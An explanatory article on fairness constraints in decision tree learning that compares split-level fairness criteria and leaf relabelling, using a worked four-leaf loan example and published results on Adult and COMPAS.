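# Fairness constraints in decision trees and the limits of local adjustment

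## How decision trees are learned and what group fairness requires

A decision tree is a model that classifies cases through a sequence of simple tests. Each test, called a split, checks one feature, for example by asking whether an applicant's income exceeds a threshold, and the result determines which branch the case follows. The path ends at a leaf, and every case that reaches the same leaf gets the same prediction. Anyone with a small tree on paper can trace why a particular applicant was rejected, which is the main reason people propose trees for decisions about credit, jobs or bail.

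A decision tree that is easy to read can still be unfair, for example by accepting one group of applicants at twice the rate of another. Since about 2010, researchers have tried to prevent this by adding fairness constraints to tree learning, which limit how far predictions may differ between groups defined by a sensitive attribute such as race or sex. Some methods correct one split or leaf at a time, while others consider the whole tree at once. Local corrections may not add up to a tree that is fair as a whole, and much of the disagreement in the field is about whether they do.

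### Building a tree from examples

The classic account of tree learning comes from Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, which describes an algorithm called ID3. The learner starts from a training set, a collection of cases whose true outcome (the label) somebody already knows. Quinlan's illustration has 14 Saturday mornings, 9 of them suitable for some unnamed activity and 5 unsuitable, with four features: outlook, temperature, humidity and wind. Any of the four could supply the test at the top of the tree, the root. To compare them, ID3 needs a measure of how mixed a set of cases is, and it uses entropy. For a set with p positive and n negative cases,

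I(p, n) = − (p/(p+n)) · log₂(p/(p+n)) − (n/(p+n)) · log₂(n/(p+n))

Entropy is 0 when all cases share a label and reaches its maximum, 1 bit, when the labels divide evenly. For the 14 mornings it is 0.940 bits. A test cuts the set into subsets, each with an entropy of its own, and the information gain of the test is the entropy before the cut minus the average entropy after it, weighted by the size of the subsets:

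gain = I(p, n) − Σᵢ ((pᵢ+nᵢ)/(p+n)) · I(pᵢ, nᵢ)

Splitting on outlook gives five sunny mornings (two suitable), four overcast ones (all suitable) and five rainy ones (three suitable). The average entropy drops to 0.694 bits, a gain of 0.246. The gain is only 0.151 bits for humidity, 0.048 for wind and 0.029 for temperature, so ID3 puts outlook at the root. It then repeats the procedure on the mornings in each subset. The overcast branch becomes a leaf because all its mornings are suitable.

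The formula also works for attributes other than the label. If p and n are the numbers of women and men, it measures how much a test reveals about a person's sex.

With real data, few branches become pure, so the learner needs a rule for stopping. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure, in which a branch ends when all its cases share a label or when the tree reaches a limit on depth or size. The leaf then predicts the majority label of its training cases. A tree grown without such limits tends to overfit, meaning that it fits accidents of the training data. *Decision Trees*, in the user guide of the popular software library scikit-learn, lists three remedies: a maximum depth, a minimum number of cases per leaf, and pruning (cutting branches back).

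This way of learning is greedy, meaning that at every node the algorithm picks the best test available there and never reconsiders it. Quinlan acknowledged that the method may overlook a better tree. Learners use it because finding the best tree of a limited size is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, although recent methods do find provably optimal trees for many datasets. Greediness matters for fairness because the root test determines which applicants face which later tests, and the learner picks it before anything is known about who will end up in an accepting leaf.

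### Why leaving out the sensitive attribute fails

Standard learners can produce biased classifiers even when race or sex is deleted from the training data, as Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2010) warned in an early paper on fair trees, *Discrimination aware decision tree learning*. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, attribute the failure of this approach, called "fairness through unawareness", to redundant encodings, which are other features that can predict the missing attribute. *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) gives ZIP code and income as examples for race in the United States. A tree trained without race can still test ZIP code, and a greedy learner will put ZIP code at the root if it has the highest information gain about past repayment. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques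 for classification without discrimination*, call this the redlining effect.

Besides the problem of proxies, the labels themselves may be biased. Kamiran and Calders describe an employment bureau whose records show companies systematically favouring white men for senior posts. Removing the column for sex doesn't change those hiring decisions, which the model is still trained to predict. As a baseline, they tried deleting all the features that correlate with sex, but the methods that did best in their experiments changed some training labels or resampled the training cases. They also point out that deleting the column may not be a legal defence, because the Australian Sex Discrimination Act of 1984 covers unfavourable treatment based on characteristics that generally go with a person's sex.

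A lender needs to record the sensitive attribute to audit how its tree's decisions differ between groups, even if the tree doesn't use that attribute.

### Criteria for fairness between groups

To say how unequal a tree is, one needs a measure. Let Ŷ = 1 stand for a favourable prediction (the applicant gets the loan), Y = 1 for a favourable true outcome (the applicant repays), and S for the sensitive attribute, with groups A and B. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires equal acceptance rates:

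P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B)

The difference between the two rates is the parity gap. In a ten-person example from Kamiran and Calders, four of five men and two of five women get the job they applied for, a gap of 40 percentage points. In practice, constraints usually allow a small gap rather than requiring zero.

Statistical parity has had critics for as long as the field has existed. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave examples in which the rates match and individuals still suffer plainly unfair treatment. Hardt and colleagues press the same point: a lender could accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, and this can happen without malice when there is little training data on the second group. They add that if the groups really do repay at different rates, statistical parity rules out even a predictor that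 makes no mistakes. Their own criteria compare only people with the same true outcome. Equal opportunity requires that those who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups, in other words the same true positive rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B, Y = 1)

Equalised odds demands this and also an equal false positive rate, the rate at which people who would default get the loan anyway:

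P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B, Y = y) for both y = 0 and y = 1

A perfect predictor always satisfies both. This is an advantage only to the extent that Y can be trusted. If Y records whether people repaid their loans, the complaint against statistical parity has some force. If Y records whom a prejudiced employer chose to hire, a predictor that matches Y exactly will reproduce the prejudice and still satisfy equalised odds. Statistical parity does not depend on Y. Choosing between these criteria therefore requires a judgement about the data, which cannot be derived from the formulas.

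All of these criteria compare groups. Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed, instead requires that any two people who are similar with respect to the task receive similar treatment.

### Adult and COMPAS

How well these methods work in experiments depends on the data, and the field relies on very few datasets. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed 558 articles on algorithmic fairness from 2014 to mid-2021 and found that 118 used the Adult dataset, 81 used COMPAS, and 35 used German Credit, the third most common.

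The Adult dataset covers 48,842 people from a 1994 survey by the US Census Bureau, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Fabris and colleagues call the task contrived, which seems right, since it is hard to think of anyone who needs the prediction. The $50,000 threshold is a bigger problem. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found that it was the 76th percentile of individual income in 1994, but the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A model that predicted a low income for every woman would be right about nine times in ten. A simple statistical model in their tests was 85% accurate overall and 92.7% accurate on women, whereas models more often do worse on disadvantaged groups. They then rebuilt the dataset with actual incomes so that they could move the threshold. Enforcing statistical parity reduced accuracy significantly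 more near $25,000, which is close to the median, than near $50,000. So when a paper reports that a fairness method reduced accuracy only slightly on Adult, the threshold may be part of the reason. Ding and colleagues also published replacement datasets from newer surveys, including an income dataset with more than 1.6 million people, and found that the effect of the same fairness method varied greatly from state to state.

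COMPAS is a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica collected the scores and later arrests of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to check the score for racial bias, and researchers have since used the data to train their own models. The usual version covers 7,214 people and records who was rearrested within two years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an error in it. ProPublica should have dropped everyone scored too late for two years of follow-up, but it kept the 998 who had been rearrested. This raises the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The false positive and false negative rates of the COMPAS score itself hardly change. A tree trained on the data is more vulnerable to the error because each leaf predicts its majority outcome, so a leaf whose true rearrest rate is somewhat below one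 half can end up predicting rearrest.

COMPAS has a deeper problem that cleaning the file would not remove, as Bao, Zhou and colleagues explain in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021). The data record arrests, although researchers want to measure offences, and police do not patrol all neighbourhoods alike. This also distorts the features on criminal history. Outcomes are missing, too, for people whom judges kept in jail. A tree with equal true positive rates on COMPAS is therefore fair with respect to arrests, but possibly unfair with respect to crimes. Researchers still use both old datasets, however. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) includes them as the field's de facto benchmark, while acknowledging their problems and adding newer census data. Fabris and colleagues advise scepticism towards any sweeping real-world claim based on these datasets, and their advice applies to most of the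 experimental evidence on fair trees.

### A worked tree

The following invented example is small enough to check by hand. A bank has records showing whether each of 200 applicants repaid, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. The tree's root split separates leaves L1 and L2 from L3 and L4, and one further split on each side separates the two leaves there. None of the three splits uses group membership.

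| Leaf | Group A | Group B | All | Repay | Default | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 10 | accept |
| L2 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 18 | 12 | accept |
| L3 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 20 | 30 | reject |
| L4 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 12 | 48 | reject |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 | |

The tree correctly classifies the 68 repayers in L1 and L2 and the 78 defaulters in L3 and L4, so its accuracy is 146 out of 200, or 73%. It accepts 60% of group A and 30% of group B, so the parity gap is 30 percentage points.

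Where does the gap come from? Everyone in a leaf gets the same answer, whatever their group. The groups are simply spread unevenly over the leaves. L1 holds 40% of group A and 20% of group B, so accepting it adds 20 points to the gap, and L2 adds another 10. Van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović, in *Fair and Optimal Decision Trees* (2022), call this contribution the partial imbalance of a leaf:

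partial imbalance = (A in leaf / all A) − (B in leaf / all B)

The parity gap is the sum of the contributions from the accepting leaves, since rejecting leaves contribute nothing. An accepting leaf with a larger share of B than of A contributes a negative amount, so imbalance in one part of a tree can cancel imbalance in another.

The root split lowers the entropy of the label from 1 bit to about 0.84, a gain of 0.16 bits. The two lower splits also have positive information gain (about 0.045 and 0.035 bits), because applicants in L1 are much safer than those in L2, and those in L4 are riskier than those in L3. A greedy learner will therefore make these splits, even though they don't change any decision. Both leaves on the left accept and both on the right reject, so a tree with only the root would also score 73%. The lower splits do, however, create four distinct groups of applicants whose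 treatment somebody could change.

Testing for equal opportunity requires repayment rates by group, which the table does not give. If members of A and B repay at the same rate within each leaf, the tree would accept about 82% of repayers and 33% of defaulters in group A, compared with 51% and 13% in group B. It would therefore fail both equal opportunity and equalised odds.

There are three ways to try to close the parity gap. The learner can penalise tests that separate the groups when it chooses each split. Leaf relabelling changes the predictions of selected leaves in a finished tree but not the splits. Both are local adjustments, made without optimising the rest of the tree. A whole-tree constraint instead limits the parity gap of the complete tree while an algorithm chooses all the splits and leaves together.

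## The case for building fairness into each split

A tree learner already gives every candidate split a score, so the simplest way to account for fairness is to change the score. Kamiran and colleagues proposed this in 2010, and many variants have followed. The rest of the algorithm still builds the tree from the root down as before, and the result is an ordinary tree that a loan officer can read. The learner needs the sensitive attribute to compute the scores, but as long as no split tests that attribute, the bank can use the finished tree without knowing an applicant's sex or race.

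The approach is also fast. In *Multiple fairness criteria in decision tree learning*, Bagriacik and Otero (2024) put the time for a standard learner at roughly m · n · log n for m features and n cases, and each added fairness measure multiplies this by a small factor. Their method uses four such measures and took about four times as long to train as C4.5, a standard learner that descends from ID3. Optimising a whole tree takes far longer. Quintanilla and Van Horebeek (2025), in *Local Statistical Parity for the Estimation of Fair Decision Trees*, note that one such method from 2019 could only be used for shallow trees.

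Fairness should also be considered early because later corrections to the leaves have to work with the sets of applicants that the splits have already formed. In the worked tree, the parity gap arises at the root, which sends 60% of group A to the left but only 30% of group B. A different root might have formed better sets.

### Gain in the label and gain in the group

The rules of 2010 compute information gain twice for every candidate split: once for the label (IG_Y) and once for the sensitive attribute (IG_S). A good split should tell the bank a lot about repayment and little about group membership. Kamiran and his co-authors tried three ways of combining the two numbers:

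- subtraction: IG_Y − IG_S
- division: IG_Y / IG_S
- addition: IG_Y + IG_S

In the worked tree, each group makes up half of the applicants, so the entropy of group membership starts at 1 bit. On the left of the root, 60 of 90 applicants belong to group A (0.918 bits), and on the right 40 of 110 do (0.946 bits). The weighted average is 0.933 bits, so the root test's information gain is about 0.07 bits for group membership, compared with 0.16 for the label. Subtracting the group gain from the label gain gives the test a score of 0.09, dividing the label gain by the group gain gives 2.4, and adding the two gives 0.23.

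Suppose a rival test has a gain of 0.12 in the label and 0.01 in the group. An ordinary learner would keep the original root, but the rival scores higher under both subtraction (0.11 against 0.09) and division (12 against 2.4). Division can also select a test that predicts almost nothing. A test with gains of 0.01 in the label and 0.0005 in the group scores 20, higher than either of the others. The ratio is undefined if a test reveals nothing about the group, as at the lower left split of the worked tree, where both leaves are exactly two-thirds group A.

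Addition favours splits that separate the groups, which makes sense only as preparation for leaf relabelling. *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models* (Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy, 2013) describes relabelling as changing the predictions of the leaves where this reduces the gap most for the accuracy lost. Relabelling a leaf with equal shares of both groups doesn't reduce the gap, because it changes both acceptance rates equally. A leaf that holds mostly one group is much more useful. The lower right split of the worked tree creates such a leaf, L3, which has 40 members of group B and 10 of group A. The split has a gain of 0.035 in the label and 0.072 in the group, so addition gives it a score of 0.107, more than twice that of the lower left split, while subtraction gives it −0.037.

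On the Adult data, with sex as the sensitive attribute, Kamiran and colleagues measured a parity gap of 16.65 points for an ordinary tree with 86.01% accuracy. Using the new splitting scores without relabelling did not reduce the gap significantly. They called this a "surprising failure" and asked for more research into its causes. The gap fell to 3.32 points, at 84.44% accuracy, when they also removed the bias from the training data beforehand.

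The worked tree suggests one cause, which is that subtraction changes the outcome only if a rival split predicts the label nearly as well and reveals less about the group. Without such a split, the root stays because its score is still positive. A learner that excludes splits with negative scores would drop the lower right split, but both leaves there reject everyone, so no decision changes and the gap remains 30 points.

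Raff, Sylvester and Mills (2017), in *Fair Forests*, presented a subtraction rule as the first method for growing fair trees, apparently unaware that it was seven years old. They replaced entropy with Gini impurity, another measure of how mixed a set is, and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1 whatever the number of categories:

I(T) = (1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²) / (1 − 1/k)

Here pᵢ is the share of category i among the cases in T, and k is the number of categories. The score of a split is its gain in the label minus its gain in the sensitive attribute, with no parameter to tune. They also extended the rule to numeric attributes such as age, using the number of standard deviations (at most three) by which a split shifts the average age in each branch. (The printed formula subtracts this shift from one, which would penalise the wrong splits. This is presumably a slip.)

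The main experiment compared single trees and random forests with several earlier fair classifiers on German Credit, Adult and the records of 147,471 hospital patients. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each grown on a random sample of the data. The fair forest had a parity gap of zero on all three datasets. It also scored zero on inconsistency, which measures how much predictions differ between similar people. Compared with ordinary trees, it was more accurate on German Credit and the hospital data but less accurate on Adult. The zeros are less impressive than they look, because a model that gives everyone the same prediction also scores zero on both measures, and on Adult it would be right about three-quarters of the time.

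A fixed subtraction doesn't let users decide how much fairness they want. GroupCART, which Peng, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *Software Engineering Principles for Fairer Systems*, introduced, adds a weight w between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − w) · IG_Y − w · IG_S

The root of the worked tree keeps a positive score up to a weight of about 0.7, but the lower right split does so only up to about 0.33. GroupCART trains up to 20 trees with different weights and tests them on held-out data. It then keeps the trees with the best combinations of accuracy and fairness and combines their votes. On Adult, this reduced the gap between the sexes from 22 points for an ordinary tree to 9, while accuracy fell from 84% to 83%. On German Credit, the gap fell from 20 points to 6, and accuracy rose from 72% to 75%.

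GroupCART did worse on other datasets. On COMPAS, the gap between racial groups narrowed only from 14 points to 13. On a bank marketing dataset, the gap between age groups grew from 12 points to 27, and accuracy dropped from 88% to 74%. Peng and colleagues compared GroupCART with an ordinary tree and four other fairness methods by combining all their measures into a single distance from a perfect model. They count GroupCART first in six of eight comparisons, although its average distance is the lowest in only three. The voting also means that a bank using GroupCART no longer has a single tree to show a rejected applicant.

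### Fair information gain

Entropy is an indirect way to measure unfairness. A split can reveal a great deal about group membership without changing anyone's treatment, as the lower right split of the worked tree does. Zhang and Ntoutsi (2019), in *FAHT*, therefore measured the disparity itself. For a set of cases D they define

Disc(D) = P(Y = 1 | A, D) − P(Y = 1 | B, D)

This is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable labels in the training data. The fairness gain of a split is the fall in this difference, averaged over the branches D_v:

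FG = |Disc(D)| − Σ_v (|D_v| / |D|) · |Disc(D_v)|

The learner then chooses the split with the highest fair information gain, which is IG_Y · FG, or IG_Y if the fairness gain is zero. A split that increases the disparity gets a negative score. Zhang and Ntoutsi preferred multiplication to addition because the two quantities are on different scales, so one could dominate the other in a sum.

FAHT is designed for data streams, where cases arrive continuously and the learner cannot store them all. It builds on the Hoeffding tree, which reads each case once, updates some counts in the leaf it reaches, and then discards it. The learner splits a leaf when a statistical bound indicates that the best test so far would very probably remain the best with more data. FAHT keeps only a few extra counts per leaf. Split-level rules have their clearest advantage in this setting, because the leaves of a streaming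 tree keep changing and any later correction to them may soon be out of date. Zhang and Zhao (2020), in *Online Decision Trees with Fairness*, add that the bias may itself change over time, and they propose a further criterion that adapts to such changes.

The experiments used Adult and a larger census dataset with 299,285 people, both in random order to imitate a stream. On Adult, an ordinary Hoeffding tree had a gap of 22.6 points between men and women and an accuracy of 83.9%. FAHT reduced the gap to 16.3 points and accuracy to 81.8%. On the census data, it reduced the gap from 6.8 to 3.2 points and accuracy from 95.1% to 94.3%. (The article prints this loss of accuracy as 8.20%, evidently a slip for 0.82%.) Zhang and Ntoutsi also put the 2010 rule into the same Hoeffding tree. On Adult, the gap stayed at 22.6 points, which agrees with the disappointing results the rule's inventors had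 reported.

Zhang and Zhao show that the ordinary learner put capital gains at the root of the Adult tree, and men are more likely than women to have large ones. FAHT chose age instead, because income tends to rise with age for both sexes. This is a good example of how a split-level rule can lead to a better feature. In lending, however, splitting on age might replace one legal problem with another, since the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act also covers age.

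It is less clear that fairness gain measures fairness. Assume again that members of A and B repay at the same rate within each leaf of the worked tree. Then 55.3% of group A and 44.7% of group B repay, a disparity of 10.7 points. Left of the root, both groups repay at the same rate. On the right, 25.0% of A and 31.4% of B repay, a disparity of 6.4 points. The weighted average of the disparities on the two sides is 3.5 points, so the root split has a fairness gain of 7.1 points and, by this measure, removes two-thirds of the disparity. But the split also raises the parity gap from zero, when everyone gets the same prediction, to 30 points.

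A split on group membership is the extreme case. Each branch then contains only one group, so the disparity within it is undefined. Counting it as zero gives the split the maximum fairness gain, 10.7 points, even though the majority rule would then accept everyone in group A and reject everyone in group B. Subtraction would instead deduct one bit from the split's score, the largest possible penalty.

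Fairness gain thus measures how well a split explains the difference in outcomes between the groups, so that people in the same branch have similar records. A proxy for the group can do this very well. In this example, the split by group would still score lower than the original root, but only because it gives so little information about repayment (0.008 bits). If group and repayment were more closely related, the information gain would offer less protection. The risk also applies to real data, because sex seems to be among the features that Zhang and Ntoutsi's trees could test on the Adult dataset.

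The exception for zero is also odd. A split that leaves the disparity unchanged keeps its full information gain, while a split that halves the disparity has its information gain multiplied by a fraction. The learner will therefore choose the first split over the second if they are equally informative, even though only the second reduces the disparity. This may seldom matter in practice, because exact zeros are rare in large datasets.

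### Limits, rankings and scores without a threshold

A learner can reject unfair splits outright instead of weighing fairness against accuracy. FFTree, which Bagriacik and Otero describe and test, never splits on the sensitive attribute and considers a feature only if its unfairness is below a limit on every measure the user has chosen. It picks the remaining feature with the highest information gain, or creates a leaf if none remain. If unfairness is measured as the difference between the shares of A and B that a split sends to the left, the root of the worked tree scores 0.30. This is above the loosest limit in their tests (0.20), so the whole tree would be a single leaf unless another feature qualified.

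This also happened with real data. Bagriacik and Otero tested 23 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, drawn from 14 datasets, and on nine of the combinations FFTree grew no tree at any limit they tried. On Adult it grew a tiny tree. Its acceptance rates for men and women differed by only 2.9 points, compared with 18.0 for C4.5, but the ratio between them was 0.41. Together these figures imply that the gap was small because the tree predicted a high income for only about 5% of men and 2% of women.

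Their own method, Fair-C4.5, avoids choosing a scale for the trade-off by using ranks. It ranks every feature by information gain and by four fairness measures, and discards any feature that another one matches or beats on all five. For the final choice they tried three strategies:

- The lexicographic strategy compares features on one measure at a time, in an order that the user sets, and moves on to the next measure only to break ties.
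- The constraint strategy excludes features whose fairness ranks add up to more than a limit, and multiplies the information rank by the sum of the fairness ranks for the rest.
- GRXFR multiplies the information rank by the average fairness rank, without a limit.

The lexicographic strategy is close to an ordinary learner when information gain comes first in the order, and it changed almost nothing on Adult. GRXFR halved the gap to 8.8 points. Over all 23 combinations, the constraint strategy had the best average rank for both accuracy and the parity gap, but none of the improvements over C4.5 was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The trees are also far too large to read. For Adult, GRXFR's has 1,641 nodes and C4.5's has 2,138.

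The table below gives the results for men and women on the Adult dataset. Results for the ordinary trees differ between rows because the experiments used different learners and test procedures, so each row is best read on its own.

| Method | Source | Parity gap: ordinary tree | Parity gap: fair method | Accuracy: ordinary tree | Accuracy: fair method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAHT | Zhang and Ntoutsi | 22.6 | 16.3 | 83.9% | 81.8% |
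| FFTree | Bagriacik and Otero | 18.0 | 2.9 | 85.0% | 80.3% |
| Fair-C4.5, lexicographic | Bagriacik and Otero | 18.0 | 18.0 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Fair-C4.5, constraint | Bagriacik and Otero | 18.0 | 13.3 | 85.0% | 82.3% |
| Fair-C4.5, GRXFR | Bagriacik and Otero | 18.0 | 8.8 | 85.0% | 83.1% |
| GroupCART (several trees) | Peng and colleagues | 22 | 9 | 84% | 83% |

All these figures assume that a leaf either accepts or rejects. Many lenders instead use a score, such as the share of repayers in the applicant's leaf, and accept everyone above a threshold that they may later move. A model with equal acceptance rates at one threshold may have very unequal rates at another. Pereira Barata, Takes and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Tree Classifier using Strong Demographic Parity*, therefore aimed for parity at every threshold at once. Their criterion, SCAFF, relies on a measure called AUC. For the label,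 AUC_Y is the probability that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter, with ties counting one half. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. AUC_S is the same quantity for the two groups, taken in whichever direction makes it larger, and here 0.5 is ideal. The criterion is

SCAFF = (1 − Θ) · AUC_Y − Θ · AUC_S

where the user sets Θ between 0 and 1. The learner makes a split only if it raises this value. In the worked tree, the root split raises AUC_Y from 0.5 to 0.73 and AUC_S from 0.5 to 0.65, so the learner accepts it as long as Θ is below about 0.6.

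Pereira Barata and colleagues tested SCAFF on Adult, bank marketing and recidivism data, comparing it with the subtraction and division rules and FAHT's rule. With age as the sensitive attribute in the bank data, SCAFF reduced AUC_S by 0.2 and AUC_Y by only 0.02. An AUC_S of 0.5 doesn't strictly guarantee parity at every threshold. If group A's scores cluster in the middle and group B's lie at both ends, the AUC can be 0.5 while a high threshold selects only members of B. This was rarely a problem in their data. AUC_S and the parity gap rose and fell together in all but one of 45 cases, which covered nine thresholds for each of five combinations of dataset and attribute. But they ran every method as a forest of 500 trees, so their comparison doesn't show how well any of these rules works in a single readable tree.

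### When fair splits guarantee a fair tree

Quintanilla and Van Horebeek point out that the 2010 rule came without a formal argument that the finished tree would be fair. They prove that a tree has statistical parity if, at every split, the test result is independent of group membership among the cases that reach that split.

The proof follows the applicants down the tree.

1. Everyone starts at the root, so the same share of each group (100%) reaches it.
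2. Take any split that equal shares of the two groups reach, say a share r of each. By assumption, the test sends the same fraction q of both groups' arrivals to the left. The left branch then receives r · q of group A and r · q of group B, and the right branch receives r · (1 − q) of each.
3. Repeating this step down the tree shows that every leaf receives equal shares of both groups. In other words, every leaf has a partial imbalance of zero.
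4. A group's acceptance rate is the sum of its shares in the accepting leaves. These shares are equal for A and B, so the acceptance rates are equal too.

The last step works no matter which leaves predict acceptance, so a bank could change any leaf's prediction in such a tree and still have statistical parity.

In the worked tree, only the lower left split meets the condition, because it sends two-thirds of each group's arrivals to L1. The root (60% of A and 30% of B go left) and the lower right split (25% of A and 57% of B go to L3) don't. The tree also shows why the condition has to hold at every split. The lower left split is neutral, but twice as many members of A as of B reach it, and it passes this imbalance on to both leaves. *Interpretable Fair Clustering* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with trees that sort people into clusters. It adds a fairness term to each split but acknowledges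 that early splits stay fixed, and it offers a variant that first grows the tree without the term and then prunes it for fairness.

The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. It also requires exact independence, which real features rarely have, and small deviations can add up. For example, a tree might have four tests in a row, each of which sends 5% of the remaining members of group A and nobody from group B to an accepting leaf. Each test is nearly neutral, but together they accept 18.5% of group A and none of group B.

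Quintanilla and Van Horebeek turned the theorem into an algorithm called C-LRT (constrained logistic regression tree). At each node it goes through the features one at a time and fits a logistic regression, a standard model in which a weighted score determines the probability of the favourable outcome. With a single feature x the score is θ₀ + θ₁x, and the split separates cases with positive scores from those with negative ones. The fit must satisfy a fairness constraint:

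|Cov(θ₀ + θ₁x, S)| ≤ c

The covariance measures how strongly the score and group membership vary together, and the user sets the limit c. C-LRT then picks the feature whose test misclassifies the fewest cases and moves on to the branches. The constraint is weaker than requiring independence, since a score can have zero covariance with group membership and still depend on it. But it keeps the fitting problem convex, so standard methods can reliably find the best solution.

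C-LRT was tested on Adult, COMPAS, a law school dataset and the exam results of 118 firefighters in Connecticut, each randomly divided into training and test data 30 times. Stricter limits made the trees fairer but less accurate, and very loose limits gave nearly the same results as the algorithm without a constraint. Some intermediate limits produced trees that were much fairer than the unconstrained ones and still made useful predictions.

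Under strict limits, C-LRT often returned a degenerate tree: a single leaf that gives everybody the majority prediction. Such trees have perfect parity and are included in the averages, so the best fairness results at strict limits partly reflect trees that make no distinctions. The form of the constraint may explain this. With only one feature, such as income, the covariance equals θ₁ · Cov(x, S), so if income is related to group membership, a strict limit can only be met by making θ₁ very small. When one outcome is much more common, an almost flat score changes sign only at extreme incomes, and nearly everyone ends up on the same side. If the outcomes are evenly balanced, however, the threshold stays close to the average income, and the split may separate the groups about as much as before. Quintanilla and Van Horebeek suggest that future work check the fairness of each possible split directly,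 which would avoid this weakness.

### Trees built by language models

A recent alternative replaces the formula with an instruction to a language model. *Talking Trees* (Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-5 tools for examining data and for growing, pruning and replacing parts of a decision tree. Working as an agent, the model tries a change, looks at the result and decides what to do next, for up to 20 rounds. Unlike a greedy learner, it can go back and replace an early split. Building a tree takes at most ten minutes and costs no more than about 30 cents. The finished tree runs without the language model, so the bank still gets one ordinary tree.

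When the prompt included a request to reduce gender bias, the resulting tree on the Adult dataset had a much smaller parity gap and a smaller difference in true positive rates than the tree built without the request. Its AUC was lower than that tree's, but still higher than that of a lightly tuned scikit-learn tree.

They then tuned the ordinary learner, running 1,000 trials of different settings for each goal. Tuned for AUC alone, it reached an AUC of 0.831, compared with the agent's 0.808, but its parity gap was 31.8 points. Tuned for parity, it reduced the gap to 9.6 points but lost about 0.1 of AUC, which put it well below the agent's fair tree. Without a minimum AUC, the search soon settled on a tree that rejects everyone, the same degenerate solution that C-LRT finds under strict limits.

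A test on school performance data showed that instructing an agent to protect one attribute can increase disparities in another. The prompt asked the agent to protect gender and did not mention parents' education. Accuracy rose from 83.1% to 85.5%, and the largest gap between either gender's rate of favourable predictions and the average rate fell from 9.9% to 6.9% of the average. But for groups defined by parental education, the largest gap rose to 20.4%. Yakushev and colleagues advise users to name every attribute they want to protect and to check the others.

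## The case for changing the leaves of a finished tree

A bank may already have a tree that its staff know well and its regulator has examined. If it grows a new tree with different splits, the staff must learn the new tree and the regulator must examine it. Leaf relabelling keeps every test and changes only the answers at some of the leaves, so the bank can list each change and state how many extra wrong decisions it causes. *Fairness-Aware Process Mining* (Qafari and van der Aalst, 2019) presents a tool that displays the ordinary tree beside the relabelled one and colours the changed leaves yellow.

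Relabelling also did better in the first experiments. The new splitting scores had achieved little on their own, but with relabelling Kamiran and colleagues reduced the gap between men and women on the Adult data to zero, with what they called reasonably high accuracy. In principle, the procedure can continue until no gap remains on a validation set (data held back for checking). Cleaning the training data beforehand does not guarantee this, because nobody knows how a model trained on the cleaned data will behave.

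### Choosing leaves as a knapsack problem

Flipping a leaf means changing its prediction from accept to reject or the reverse. Two numbers describe each flip. The first is the number of extra errors, which is the difference between the repayers and the defaulters in the leaf. The second is the change in the parity gap. Flipping an accepting leaf removes its partial imbalance from the gap, and flipping a rejecting leaf adds its partial imbalance. For the worked tree, this gives:

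| Leaf | Flip | Change in gap (points) | Extra errors | Gap reduction per extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | accept to reject | −20 | 40 | 0.5 |
| L2 | accept to reject | −10 | 6 | 1.7 |
| L3 | reject to accept | −30 | 10 | 3.0 |
| L4 | reject to accept | 0 | 36 | 0 |

Flipping L3 closes the whole gap. The tree then accepts 70% of each group, and its accuracy falls from 73% to 68%.

The effects of several flips simply add up, because each applicant is in exactly one leaf. If eᵢ is the number of extra errors from flipping leaf i and dᵢ is the resulting reduction in the gap, the task is to choose a set F of leaves that will

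minimise Σ eᵢ over F, subject to Σ dᵢ over F ≥ current gap − target gap

This is a form of the knapsack problem, in which a hiker with a weight limit chooses the most valuable set of items to pack. Here the items are the leaves that keep their majority label. A kept leaf's value is the number of errors it avoids, and its weight is the part of the gap it leaves in place. Suppose the bank wants a gap of at most 20 points. Flipping L1, L2 and L3 would produce a gap of −30, so the kept leaves may add back up to 50 points. Together, L1 and L3 weigh exactly 50 points and avoid 50 errors, more than any other set within the limit. The bank should therefore flip only L2, which adds 6 errors.

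The 2010 procedure is a heuristic that sorts the leaves by gap reduction per unit of accuracy lost and flips their labels in that order until the gap is small enough. In the worked tree, it would flip only L3, which reduces the gap by 30 points when the bank needed only 10, and adds 10 errors instead of 6. An exact solution is rarely hard to find. A tree with four leaves has only 16 possible labellings, and for larger trees dynamic programming can build a table of the largest gap reduction available for each number of errors.

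Relabelling works best on an unpruned tree. The two lower splits in the worked example change no decision, so a bank might reasonably remove them. That would leave two large leaves, one accepting and one rejecting. Flipping either would also close the gap, but only by giving everyone the same answer, with 46 extra errors instead of 10. More leaves give more choices of what to relabel, although each leaf is based on fewer cases.

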